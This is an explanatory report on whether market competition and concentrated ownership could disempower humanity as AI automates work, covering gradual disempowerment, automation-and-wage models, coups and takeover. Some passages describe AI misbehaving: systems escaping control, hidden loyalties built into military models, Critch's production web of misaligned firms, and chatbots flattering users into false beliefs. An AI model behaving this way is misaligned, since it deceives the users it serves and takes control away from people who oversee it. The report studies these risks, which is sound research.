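# Is capitalism's concentration of wealth and power an AI catastrophe risk?

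## What does it mean to call capitalism an AI risk?

Calling capitalism an AI risk means claiming that ordinary market competition in an economy where a minority owns most of the productive assets could leave most people without power once artificial intelligence (AI) can do their work. Companies would replace workers to increase profits. Income once paid as wages would go to owners, whose political influence would grow with their wealth. Every step could be legal, and most would be considered good management.

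Suppose an insurance company employs 2,000 people to settle claims, and a new AI system can do the job at a tenth of the cost. The company buys it and cuts its premiums. Rival insurers have to do the same or lose customers, and within a few years they all have. Nobody has behaved badly, since a chief executive who kept the staff would have lost the business, and the staff would have lost their jobs anyway. The former claims handlers apply to hauliers, accountants and retailers, whose managers have been making the same calculation. *Gradual disempowerment*, a briefing from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, points out that early adopters of AI experience success rather than a loss of control, which is why competitors copy them. The claims handlers lose bargaining power as well as their wages. Employers and governments have to reckon with workers who can strike or quit, or threaten to,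 but those threats have no force when nobody needs the workers' labour.

### Terms

In this debate, capitalism means an economy in which private owners hold most productive assets and firms compete for profit. Competition pushes the insurers to automate even if their managers would rather not, and the resulting profits go to the firms' owners. Capital is everything productive other than human labour. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, gives the example of a barber's chair and scissors. Factories, software, chips and trained AI models are capital too.

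The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers, and the capital share is the fraction that goes to owners of capital. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, put the American labour share at around 60% for over a century, and Trammell puts the capital share in rich countries at between 20 and 40%. Wages can rise even as the labour share falls. Suppose a country has an income of 100, of which workers get 60 and owners 40. If AI triples the total to 300 and wages rise to 75, workers are a quarter better off, but their share drops to 25% and owners get 225, more than five times what they had. The argument about power depends mostly on the share, because influence is relative. It depends on who can outbid whom and whose taxes the government cannot do without.

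Power concentration means that a small group of humans comes to hold most economic and political power. The world is some way from that. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that Walmart, the largest company by revenue, takes in the equivalent of about 0.6% of world output, and that over two billion people live in electoral democracies. In the most extreme case, a handful of people would make all the important decisions about the future.

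Alignment usually means the degree to which an AI system does what its developers or users want. Kulveit and colleagues also use the word more widely, for how far economies and states satisfy what humans want, and confusing the two senses leads to misreading much of the literature. The software in the insurance story was aligned in the narrow sense, because it did exactly what its buyer asked. That compliance is a large part of its commercial value. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, describes a compliant artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that could do more or less any human job) as the worker capitalists dream of, with no wages and no union. The insurance story involves misalignment only in the wide sense. Lovely reports that friends on the left use the word in that sense when they call capitalism "the real misaligned superintelligence".

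An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Kulveit and colleagues count the permanent disempowerment of humanity as one. Most of what people dislike about inequality is far less severe, so anyone who links capitalism to catastrophe has to explain how one could lead to the other.

### Three claims under one name

Writers who blame capitalism for AI risk may mean any of three things, and good evidence for one can be nearly worthless for another.

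Claim A is that market forces and concentrated ownership leave most people powerless beneath a small group of human owners, who stay in charge. Lost wages are part of the mechanism. Another part, according to 80,000 Hours, is that an owner with an AI workforce doesn't have to persuade workers that the work is good, or at least acceptable. Leaders of big undertakings have always had to do this because they needed a lot of people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run.

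Evidence for A would have to show that the labour share falls and stays down as AI takes over tasks, that only a few people own the capital that gains, that those people can turn wealth into political decisions, and that governments stop responding to everyone else. The second condition would fail if shares were widely held, and the last would fail if voters could enforce a tax on capital. Even if all four conditions held, the result might not be a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) requires a pathway from concentration to catastrophe or permanent disempowerment to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. That seems the right standard, but it is hard to meet because elections, courts, unions and tax authorities have all reined in great fortunes before.

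Claim B is that the same forces leave all humans powerless, including owners. Owners hand more and more decisions to AI because rivals who do so perform better, until they legally own companies they can no longer control. 80,000 Hours imagines a corporate board that tries to change direction against the advice of its AI systems. The share price collapses because the systems had the better strategy.

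Even very high unemployment would be almost no evidence for B, because the money workers lose would still go to human shareholders. The main criticism in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, is that if people stop earning wages but still own capital, the result is extreme concentration among humans, which is claim A. According to the notes, markets could cause this without anyone seizing power, but the disempowerment of everybody is much harder to believe unless the AI is misaligned. Evidence for B would therefore have to concern control more than income. Examples would be AI systems that hold property or direct spending on their own behalf, officials who cannot reverse what an automated agency does, and companies that fall behind competitors whenever their managers overrule the software. Such evidence is harder to collect than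 wage data, so B relies more on theory.

80,000 Hours keeps separate briefings on A and B but concedes that there is no clean distinction between them and that many scenarios will involve some of both.

Claim C is that the profit motive makes other AI dangers worse, for example by rewarding haste. The disaster might be an engineered pandemic or a system that escapes its developers' control, and it could happen even at full employment. The relevant evidence is whether AI companies shorten tests or drop safety promises when rivals gain on them, and whether developers without shareholders do any better.

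In February 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026). The original, from September 2023, committed it to stricter safeguards whenever a model crossed certain capability thresholds. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the new version dropped a pledge to stop training past a threshold unless the company could be certain of safety. It quotes an executive who said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", which seems to support claim C. Anthropic's own announcement gives more mixed reasons: thresholds that turned out to be ambiguous, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements that would be very hard for one company to meet alone. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks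 within months of the 2023 policy. If so, rivalry had earlier helped to spread caution. A government laboratory racing a foreign government might have made the same retreat, so the episode is decent evidence that competition weakens safety promises but weaker evidence that profit is the reason.

Specialists treat concentration and racing as separate problems. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 risks over three anonymous rounds in late 2025. Between rounds, the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their ratings. The panel's average estimate of the probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, if organisations and governments add no new precautions, was 18.0% for "power centralization" (close to claim A) and 16.6% for "competitive dynamics" (close to claim C). With pragmatic precautions,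 the estimate for competitive dynamics fell to 7%, but the estimate for power centralization fell only to 11%. One panellist's explanation was that the organisations developing AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits, so the process reinforces itself.

These percentages use a broad definition of "catastrophic", which could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible such as democratic norms. A single bad hurricane can cost $100 billion. Forecasting tournaments with a much stricter threshold, 800 million deaths in one of them, produced estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% for the same date. The categories are also broader than the claims about capitalism. "Power centralization" includes concentration by any route, even a coup, and "competitive dynamics" covers states as well as firms.

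### How this differs from a takeover or a coup

In an AI takeover, AI systems seize control against the will of the humans who run them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the broader term "loss of control" for scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Loss of control requires systems with both the capabilities to bring it about and a propensity to use them, and misaligned goals make it more likely. Claim A doesn't require such a propensity and could hold even if AI systems were fully obedient. Claim B is closer to a takeover because humans lose control in both, but in B they give it up gradually through decisions that are each sensible.

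The term "loss of control" can refer to more than one of these. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses it both for scenarios in which people passively cede control and for those in which AI systems actively undermine it, and lists gradual, systemic change as one of the routes. Someone who expects "loss of control" may therefore mean a machine revolt or something much more like claim B.

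In a coup, unlike a takeover, humans seize power, using AI systems they command to capture a state or another powerful institution. 80,000 Hours describes several ways this could happen: an official has military AI trained to obey that official instead of the law, a company's leaders build a hidden loyalty into systems that the army later adopts, or attackers hack an automated force. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists military power grabs and economic concentration as distinct mechanisms. A coup might leave a few people in power, as in claim A, but it has plotters whom defenders can look for. Auditors can search a model for a secret loyalty, and prosecutors can charge a conspirator. Under claim A there may be no plot to find, and the owners could sincerely support democracy.

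Someone could still decide to seize power late in the process. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, AI companies supply most of the American government's tax revenue by 2032. By 2035, the executives of two of them could seize the council that directs national AI development, but they don't need to because their systems already shape every decision it makes. The charity believes more generally that concentrated wealth makes a later power grab easier. If so, claim A describes a possible first stage of a coup as well as an alternative to one.

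### Where the idea comes from

The worry about concentration is much older than computers. In *Capital, Volume I* (1867), Marx predicted that competition would gather capital into the hands of ever fewer magnates ("One capitalist always kills many") until the workers expropriated them. The leading industrial countries never had that revolution. Dominic Leggett's conference paper *Feeding the Beast* (2021), cited in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), linked superintelligence to corporate capitalism in its subtitle. Lovely's Jacobin cover story, *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), brought the subject to socialist readers. The paper by Kulveit and colleagues appeared in January 2025, as did *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, by the economist Carvalho. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* and Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's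 *The Intelligence Curse* also came out in 2025, and Trammell and Patel's essay appeared in the last week of that year. In 2026 *Extinction-level capitalism*, by the lawyer and programmer Matthew Butterick, made a version of the case that requires neither malign actors nor malfunctioning AI, while *Why do we need social singularity?* criticised the gradual scenarios as a class. Most of this recent work concerns claim A, claim B or the disputed ground between them. From here on, the report focuses on those two claims and discusses claim C only where competition among AI developers bears on them.

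## How could ordinary competition take control away from people?

The most detailed answer is *Gradual Disempowerment*, the January 2025 paper in which Kulveit and colleagues argue for claim B, that everybody could lose control, owners included. At the International Conference on Machine Learning that July, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, presented a version of it as a position paper, a type of paper that argues for a view. The work contains no experiment and no new data. It is a chain of reasoning with six claims, some of which have far better support than others:

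1. People steer large social systems such as economies and governments, and those systems give people roughly what they want, though nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. Two things keep the systems on course: what people deliberately do, and the systems' reliance on human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely on people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
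4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make trouble in the others worse.
6. If several of them drift together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive.

Most of this argument rests on the distinction between explicit control and implicit alignment. People exercise explicit control deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting a company or buying one product instead of another. Implicit alignment comes from dependence on people. A mine owner who despises miners still has to pay them enough to stay alive and keep working. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence accounts for most of people's influence, and that people overlook it because they have never seen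 a society without it. That's plausible, but it also means nobody can directly observe what happens when the dependence ends. The nearest comparison is states that live on oil income and so need their citizens' work less.

### Work and spending

The economic part of the argument starts from the fact that people do most of the buying and much of the producing. In the United States, consumer spending is around 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), and the labour share, as already mentioned, is about 60%. Kulveit and colleagues use coffee as an example. Farmers, agricultural scientists, hauliers and baristas, nearly all of them working for their own ends, get a cup to a customer, who can pay for it because somebody wants the customer's work too. If the customer's wages disappear, the supply chain may work as well as before, but it will no longer serve that customer.

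Both figures come from standard statistical sources, though the labour-share series, from the Penn World Table, begins in 1950 and so can't by itself support the claim that the share has held steady for over a century. The figures are good evidence of who earns and buys, but weaker evidence of who decides. Shareholders are also consumers, so if all income went to them, household spending could in principle stay near 70% of GDP, with far fewer households doing most of it.

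When earlier machines replaced workers, people found other work. Kulveit and colleagues, following the economists Korinek and Stiglitz, think AI differs because it could compete across nearly all mental work at once. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person still has to decide which sums are worth doing. An AI system can increasingly do both. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified graph, inspired by other economists' simulations, in which wages rise for a while as automation spreads and then collapse before it is complete. The graph is an illustration, not a forecast, but if it's roughly right, wages could still collapse after rising for several years.

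### Four pressures towards adoption

Competition is the most important pressure, as in the insurance example. Kulveit and colleagues expect it to push companies to give AI systems decisions as well as tasks once they can choose investments and suppliers better and faster than managers. Close human oversight would then become a handicap. They cite two business books for this, from 2017 and 2022, which are too old to have measured whether companies that stopped supervising today's AI agents did better than companies that kept supervising them.

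AI is easy to copy. A surgeon takes more than a decade to train and can operate in only one place at a time, while a trained AI model can run in thousands of places at once, day and night, for the price of the computing. Its developer can also update every copy together. Investors have reason to prefer businesses that can grow without hiring.

Regulation also adds costs to employing people that firms avoid by using AI. Employers have to deal with minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax, while AI systems, according to Kulveit and colleagues, operate in a "regulatory vacuum". They give no source, and the phrase is too strong. As *Why do we need social singularity?* points out, China issued binding rules on generative AI in 2023 and the European Union passed its own AI law in 2024. But the difference in cost remains, since neither law imposes anything like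 a payroll tax on a firm that replaces a clerk with software.

The last pressure is falling investment in human skills. If students expect machines to take over translation, fewer of them study it, and agencies stop paying to train juniors. A few years later good translators are scarce, and clients turn to AI partly because they can't find a person to do the work. This claim has no citation either, and the effect could partly correct itself, because scarce translators can charge more, which attracts newcomers. The size of that correction would depend on whether clients still want a human translator at the higher price.

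### A firm that keeps its human sign-off

Suppose two freight brokers, Harrow and Castle, use AI to match loads with lorries and propose a price. At both firms an employee approves every deal. Each approval costs £8 in staff time and prevents an average of £12 in mistakes, so both firms are right to keep this step.

The software improves until the mistakes it makes unsupervised cost only £3 a load. Castle then drops the approval step, which leaves it £5 a load better off and lets it answer enquiries in two seconds, while Harrow takes twenty minutes. Many of Harrow's customers have automated their purchasing, and their systems accept the first reasonable quote, so Harrow loses loads even when its price is just as good.

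Harrow's managers try a compromise in which staff approve deals in batches, spending about fifteen seconds on each deal. A person still formally approves every contract, but nobody can judge a freight contract in fifteen seconds. Eventually Harrow drops the step too, or sells itself to Castle. Five years later, the directors want to restore human approval. They have the legal right to do so, but they have lost the people who knew how to price a load, and they would lose customers to competitors if they went back to the old process.

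In this story, sign-off lasts only as long as it saves the firm more than it costs. If the Harrow clerks had also refused to book drivers who had been at the wheel too long, other road users would have benefited, but the directors would have ignored that benefit because it never entered Harrow's accounts. Competition would remove that sort of oversight early.

The process can also stop. Both brokers would keep their clerks if an unsupervised mistake could bankrupt the firm. If the law required every firm to have human approval, neither broker would lose business to the other by complying, just as no airline loses business to a rival with one pilot when the rules require two. Kulveit and colleagues accept that such rules can help for a time, but they expect pressure against the rules to grow, because the more money a rule costs firms, the more they gain by getting around it.

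### A model of the race

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, put competition of this kind into mathematics, though for jobs and not for sign-off. In their model, several identical firms each choose what fraction of their tasks to automate. Every automated task saves the firm an amount s, the wage minus the cost of the AI. It also costs the industry an amount ℓ in lost sales, because the worker who used to do the task has less to spend:

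ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

Here w is the wage, λ is the fraction of income that workers spend on the industry's products, and η is the fraction of lost pay that they recover through new jobs or benefits. With N firms in the industry, a firm that lays someone off loses only ℓ/N in sales, and its rivals lose the rest. If k is how quickly the remaining tasks get harder to automate, each firm makes the most profit by automating a fraction (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks, whatever the others do. Their combined profit would be highest if each automated a smaller fraction, (s − ℓ)/k.

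In one of the paper's illustrative examples, the wage is 1, the AI's cost is 0.3, λ is 0.5, η is 0.3 and k is 1, so s is 0.7 and ℓ is 0.35. Seven competing firms would each automate 65% of their tasks, although their joint profits would peak at 35%. A monopolist would stop at 35% because it bears the whole loss of sales.

In this model, every manager still gains by automating, even if they all see the loss coming and publicly agree that restraint would be better. This supports a central part of the argument about disempowerment against the objection that sensible people would notice the problem and stop.

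The model doesn't support the rest of the argument. The automation race leaves owners as well as workers worse off, so it can't explain how wealth would concentrate. Industries with fewer firms also over-automate less in the model, which makes it hard to blame both competition and monopoly. The result depends on displaced workers losing income. If they find better-paid work (η above 1), competing firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider that unlikely because studies of past layoffs found large, lasting losses of earnings.

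Competition could also take control away suddenly. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), another theoretical model, contains one case in which firms gradually reduce their human share and another in which AI-run firms replace a whole industry of human ones as soon as they can produce more cheaply. Unemployment in the same economy might rise slowly and then jump. In that case, the slow phase would be a poor guide to how much time was left to respond.

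### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes, the milder of which is relative disempowerment. In it, people stay well off, or even grow richer, but have less and less say in what the economy does. Wages shrink towards nothing as a share of GDP, and people live on dividends, government payments or a basic income. GDP rises fast, but more and more of it consists of computing facilities and calculations that serve no human purpose. Kulveit and colleagues count this as an enormous loss even if nobody's standard of living falls, though that judgement is open to dispute.

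In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. If a field earns £200 a year growing wheat and £1,000 hosting a data centre, it will go to the data centre, and enough such sales will make bread expensive. Suppliers might also stop maintaining things that only humans need, and financial markets might move too fast for people to take part. In the most extreme case, Kulveit and colleagues compare humans to cattle on an industrial farm, which live in a system they neither understand nor influence.

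The objection from *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* applies here. If the money that outbids the wheat farmer belongs to shareholders, the result is claim A. For humanity as a whole to be outbid, AI systems would have to hold money or direct it for ends that no owner chose. This is the weakest step in the economic case. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some AI systems may effectively own themselves, and that AI will work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee, but their sources for both points are blog essays from 2016 and 2019.

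### Culture

A similar argument applies to culture. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas, customs and stories as things that spread from host to host, as microbes do. A good recipe or a fair way of settling disputes tended to spread because the communities that had it did well. The spread of harmful ideas was limited because a cult that ruined its members eventually had no one left to pass its ideas on. Once AI systems write, recommend and even consume much of what circulates, a vicious ideology would need fewer human followers to survive.

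People might welcome the change at first. AI companions offer patience and affection that many people can't get elsewhere, and the more social life passes through AI, the harder it becomes to stay out. A LessWrong post, *gradual disempowerment monthly roundup*, summarises a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of "My Boyfriend is AI", an online forum of 27,000 people interested in AI partners. Most of the romances had started by accident. A quarter of users reported benefits such as less loneliness, while some described dependency, or grief when a company updated the model. The forum's members aren't representative of the general public, but the study shows that attachment can grow without anyone planning it.

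Kulveit and colleagues give "Sydney" as an example of an idea that spreads through machines. Sydney was a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot slipped into in early 2023. Users posted their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in training data. Models from other companies now fall into the character after a few lines of prompting, so machine output does pass into culture and back into machines. The harm so far is small, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, and it is conjecture that this process would lead to humans losing control of culture.

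### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

There is better data on how individuals defer to AI. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

In the study, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. Transcripts seldom reveal someone's real values, so the study mostly measures the potential for disempowerment. If an AI model confirms a user's delusion about a government plot, the potential for distorted beliefs is severe. The potential is also severe, in a different way, when a user lets the model make decisions across many areas of life. One Claude model screened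 out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one graded the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief and acted on it appeared in 0.048%, and signs of actions that the user regretted or disowned appeared in 0.018%. Some users, for example, had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by the AI and then written things like "it wasn't me". About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software, which made up about 40% of all use. At 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations.

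The severe rates are approximate. In tests, more than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, one level can be the difference between moderate and severe. Severe cases are so rare that misgrading a few conversations in every thousand would change the rates a lot.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, from late 2024 to late 2025, moderate and severe cases became more common, especially from about June 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the models, the users or the kind of person who leaves ratings had changed. Users also gave a thumbs-up to conversations with disempowering potential more often than to the average conversation. A company that trained its product purely on approval might therefore drift towards flattering users and making decisions for them, and a more scrupulous rival might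 lose customers. But the researchers also tested a model of the kind Anthropic uses to score answers during training. On 360 artificial prompts, selecting the answers it scored highest barely changed how common disempowering replies were.

These findings can't show whether a society is losing control. The study covers one company's chatbot, looks at each conversation in isolation, and has no comparison with people who took advice from friends, horoscopes or newspapers. Its definition also leaves out power in the ordinary sense, so a prisoner who sees the situation clearly and acts on sincere values counts as more empowered than a billionaire whom a chatbot has flattered into a delusion. Sharma and colleagues do suggest that teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, and that if the people in those teams defer too much to the AI, important work will reflect human values less.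 To test that, researchers would have to find out whether the teams that defer most also outcompete the others, and this study didn't look at teams.

### The state

Governments have depended on their people for taxes, soldiers and the everyday cooperation that lets them rule without constant force. Even a dictator needs police, who have families and can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues draw on scholars such as Charles Tilly and Margaret Levi, who studied how this dependence made rulers more responsive. This is probably the best-supported part of the argument.

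AI could weaken each of these ties. Governments might get most of their tax revenue from AI companies. Automated surveillance and weapons would reduce the need for willing officers, and might let a government stop a protest before it began. AI systems might draft laws too complex for citizens or members of parliament to understand without more AI. Governments would have reasons to accept these changes, because rival states would be making them too, they would cost less, and software doesn't take bribes or form factions.

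In the relative version, services improve, crime falls and elections carry on, but politicians depend on advice they can't check, and voters have little to bargain with between elections. In the absolute version, the state protects itself and treats people as a nuisance. The history behind these scenarios is solid, but it concerns governments that needed people. How governments will act once they no longer need people is an inference.

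### How losses in one area could deepen the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence parts of a society have on each other can spread harm as well as correct it. Governments can restrain companies, and public opinion can restrain governments, but companies can also influence both. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape law and public attitudes. In the freight example, Castle could spend some of its savings on lobbying against a law that required human approval and on advertising that made approval look old-fashioned.

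Even a policy that makes the economy serve people again might weaken their control over the government. If wages collapsed and the government taxed AI companies to pay every citizen an income, citizens who used to fund the government would depend on its payments. A minister who disliked a protest movement could then punish its members by withholding their income. Similarly, if people gave the government power to filter AI propaganda, whoever ran the filter could influence what everyone believed.

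This is coherent, but the examples are selective. Governments later taxed tobacco heavily, restricted its advertising and took the companies to court. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects more generally that the scenario includes feedback loops that make things worse but none that slow the decline. People appear as onlookers, although workers have long resisted new machines, from the Luddites of 1811 to the Hollywood writers who demanded limits on AI during their 2023 strike. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, with the European Union cushioning job losses and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controlling deployment, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

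That criticism is fair but doesn't refute the scenario. Jedlička shows that conflict is likely, not that the people who object would win. The Luddites resisted and lost, and Kulveit and colleagues would answer that automated policing makes resistance less likely to succeed.

Whether people could reverse their losses matters more than whether they object to them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge, so depending on AI needn't disempower them. Permanent disempowerment would require people to lose both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. Harrow's directors could no longer restore sign-off on their own, but a law binding every broker could still have restored it. Kulveit and colleagues call the final state "effectively irreversible", which would be true only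 if such laws were permanently out of reach everywhere. They give reasons why this might happen, but no evidence that it has begun.

### Companies that trade mainly with each other

Andrew Critch told a similar story in 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In his story, software companies sell an assistant that can do most of a manager's job, and firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms, in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, find it quickest to deal with each other and form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Their workers leave with generous retirement packages.

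Goods become very cheap, which makes it hard to bring a competition case against the companies, because such cases depend on showing harm to consumers. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the facilities are well defended and people depend on them. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen, and humans die out.

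Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep up, with the same ending each time. Critch calls such a process "agent-agnostic", meaning that it doesn't matter who takes which step. A harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people lead at different moments, and someone stops to look in a window and then catches up, but the group still arrives. If competition works like this, fixing or shutting down one company won't change the outcome, because another will take its place.

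Kulveit and colleagues describe the same mechanism but with a wider scope, since they add culture and the state and allow for endings in which people survive in comfort. In Critch's story, the software is misaligned in the narrow sense because the companies' true objectives are opaque products of training, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even if each system did what it was told. In a 2024 passage that they quote, Critch estimates a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that ends in extinction, on top of the risk from other dangers. This is a personal judgement, and few of the steps behind it can be measured.

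Competition explains why slow companies disappear in this story, but not why the survivors would act against their own shareholders, who also need oxygen. A company whose software did what its owners wanted could be just as automated and trade just as fast. One answer is that the software doesn't do what the owners want. Another is that each company's owners keep all the profit from using up a river but bear only a small part of the harm, as with the lost sales in *The AI Layoff Trap*, so even perfectly obedient systems could drain it. Governments exist partly to prevent such damage, but in the version with automated banks, some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies and then boom, and stricter countries either follow or lose their importance.

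## Who would own the economy if machines did the work?

In all of these stories, somebody still owns the companies, at least on paper. If wages disappeared, almost all income would come from profits, rent and interest, so people's place in the economy would depend on what they owned. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel conclude that unless governments redistribute on a huge scale, nearly everything will eventually belong to whoever is richest when machines take over the work, or to their heirs. If they're right, claim A could be true without a plot or a monopoly.

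### Why Piketty was probably wrong about the past

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate from one generation to the next until a war or some other shock interrupts it. The rich save a larger share of their income than the poor, and they earn higher returns, partly because they can pay for better managers. Between 1980 and 2010, for example, larger American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones.

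Trammell and Patel accept all this but think something else has limited inequality. A carpenter gets little use out of a third hammer. As hammers multiply, each one earns its owner less, and carpenters can charge more because they are now scarce relative to hammers. So when the rich save and invest, they raise other people's wages and lower the returns on their own capital. Inequality can still grow for other reasons, but the part that comes from accumulating capital tends to correct itself.

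The strength of the correction depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily capital can replace labour in production. If it is above 1, extra capital raises capital's share of income and Piketty's spiral can start, but if it is below 1, extra capital lowers that share. Most of the evidence puts it below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found this result very robust, at least for the United States. They add that if machines had been good substitutes for workers all along, factories would in effect have been building more factories for generations, and growth would have kept accelerating. Growth in the richest countries has instead been roughly steady.

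Piketty's own evidence came from Britain and France, which had less capital relative to output in the middle of the twentieth century than before or since. The hammer argument implies that capital's share of income should have risen in those years, but it fell. This is weak grounds for rejecting the standard view, because it covers only two countries over a few decades, and both governments were regulating capital unusually heavily at the time. The economist Matthew Rognlie also left out housing, adjusted for depreciation and prices, and found that the amount of capital and its share of income had moved in opposite directions, as the hammer argument predicts.

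### A worked example

Economists often describe this relationship with a formula called the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. The number a sets how much weight capital has, and r sets how easily capital and labour replace each other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r). If competition makes firms pay for each worker and each machine what the last one adds to output, capital's share of income is:

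aK^r / [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]

Suppose a is 1/3 and there is one unit of capital per worker. Output per worker is then 1, and owners get 33% of it, whatever the elasticity. Now suppose capital per worker rises from 1 to 10.

| | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | 1.43 | 2.96 |
| Capital share | about 5% | about 61% |
| Owners' total income | down 80% | up more than fivefold |
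| Wage | up 104% | up 72% |

If capital per worker rises tenfold and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 0.5, the owners' income falls to a fifth of its original level. If the elasticity is 2, the owners' income rises sharply and workers' share of income drops from 67% to 39%, but the wage still rises by 72%. If capital per worker then reached 100 times its original level, labour's share would fall to 17% and the wage would be four times its original level.

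So the labour share can fall without the wage falling, and in this formula more capital can never lower the wage. It could do so only if the technology itself changed so that machines could do things that used to need a person.

### What full automation changes

Trammell and Patel use "full automation" to mean that capital is abundant and machines could produce every good and service, or a close substitute for it. People may still work, and some may earn a great deal, but nothing that customers value depends on them. Extra capital no longer needs extra workers to be useful. Robots can build and maintain other robots, so their owners can keep adding more without wiping out the returns. In nearly all the models, labour's share of income falls. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reviewed this literature and found that fully automating production would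 sharply raise growth and lower the labour share.

Wages are a harder question, and their path may be deceptive. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide all work into tiny tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs for each. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises as technology improves, and only people can do the rest. The tasks complement each other, as hammers and hands do.

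In this model, automation raises wages at first, because cheap machine work makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. But each newly automated task also displaces workers, who move into the tasks that are left. Eventually there are more workers than those tasks can use, so some have to take work that machines also do, for what it would cost to have a machine do it. Since employers can hire from that group, no other worker can charge more either.

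In units where one machine does the work of one person, the turning point comes when the automated fraction of tasks reaches K/(K + L). With ten times as many machines as workers, that is 10/11, or about 91%. In Korinek and Suh's illustration, where tasks complement each other very strongly, wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, and soon afterwards start to fall, eventually by roughly 85%. When wages reach their lowest point, a tenth of all tasks still require a person. So a low elasticity, which protected workers in the hammer economy, does not protect them here once few enough tasks require people.

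Investment can delay the turning point, because more machines make people scarce again. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation, and they simulate four versions of it. In the gentlest, machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year, and wages rise indefinitely. In the next two, automation is completed in 20 years or in five, the ends of a range that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. If it takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete, after which output grows by 18% a year. If it takes five, wages collapse after about three. In the last version, a burst of automation leaves behind a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse, but investment catches up, and they grow again from about the ninth year. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which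 retells these scenarios for a wider readership, stresses that automation can lower wages just by happening too fast, even if it is never completed.

The size of the fall depends on the model's numbers. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, the wage after the collapse is about 36% of the starting wage. Small changes to the assumptions can greatly affect wages. If 10% of income goes to a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages peak after about ten years even in the gentlest version. If machines also automate research, general technical progress can raise wages again, so that workers have a small share of an enormous and fast-growing income. The prediction that labour's share would fall is therefore much firmer than any prediction about wages.

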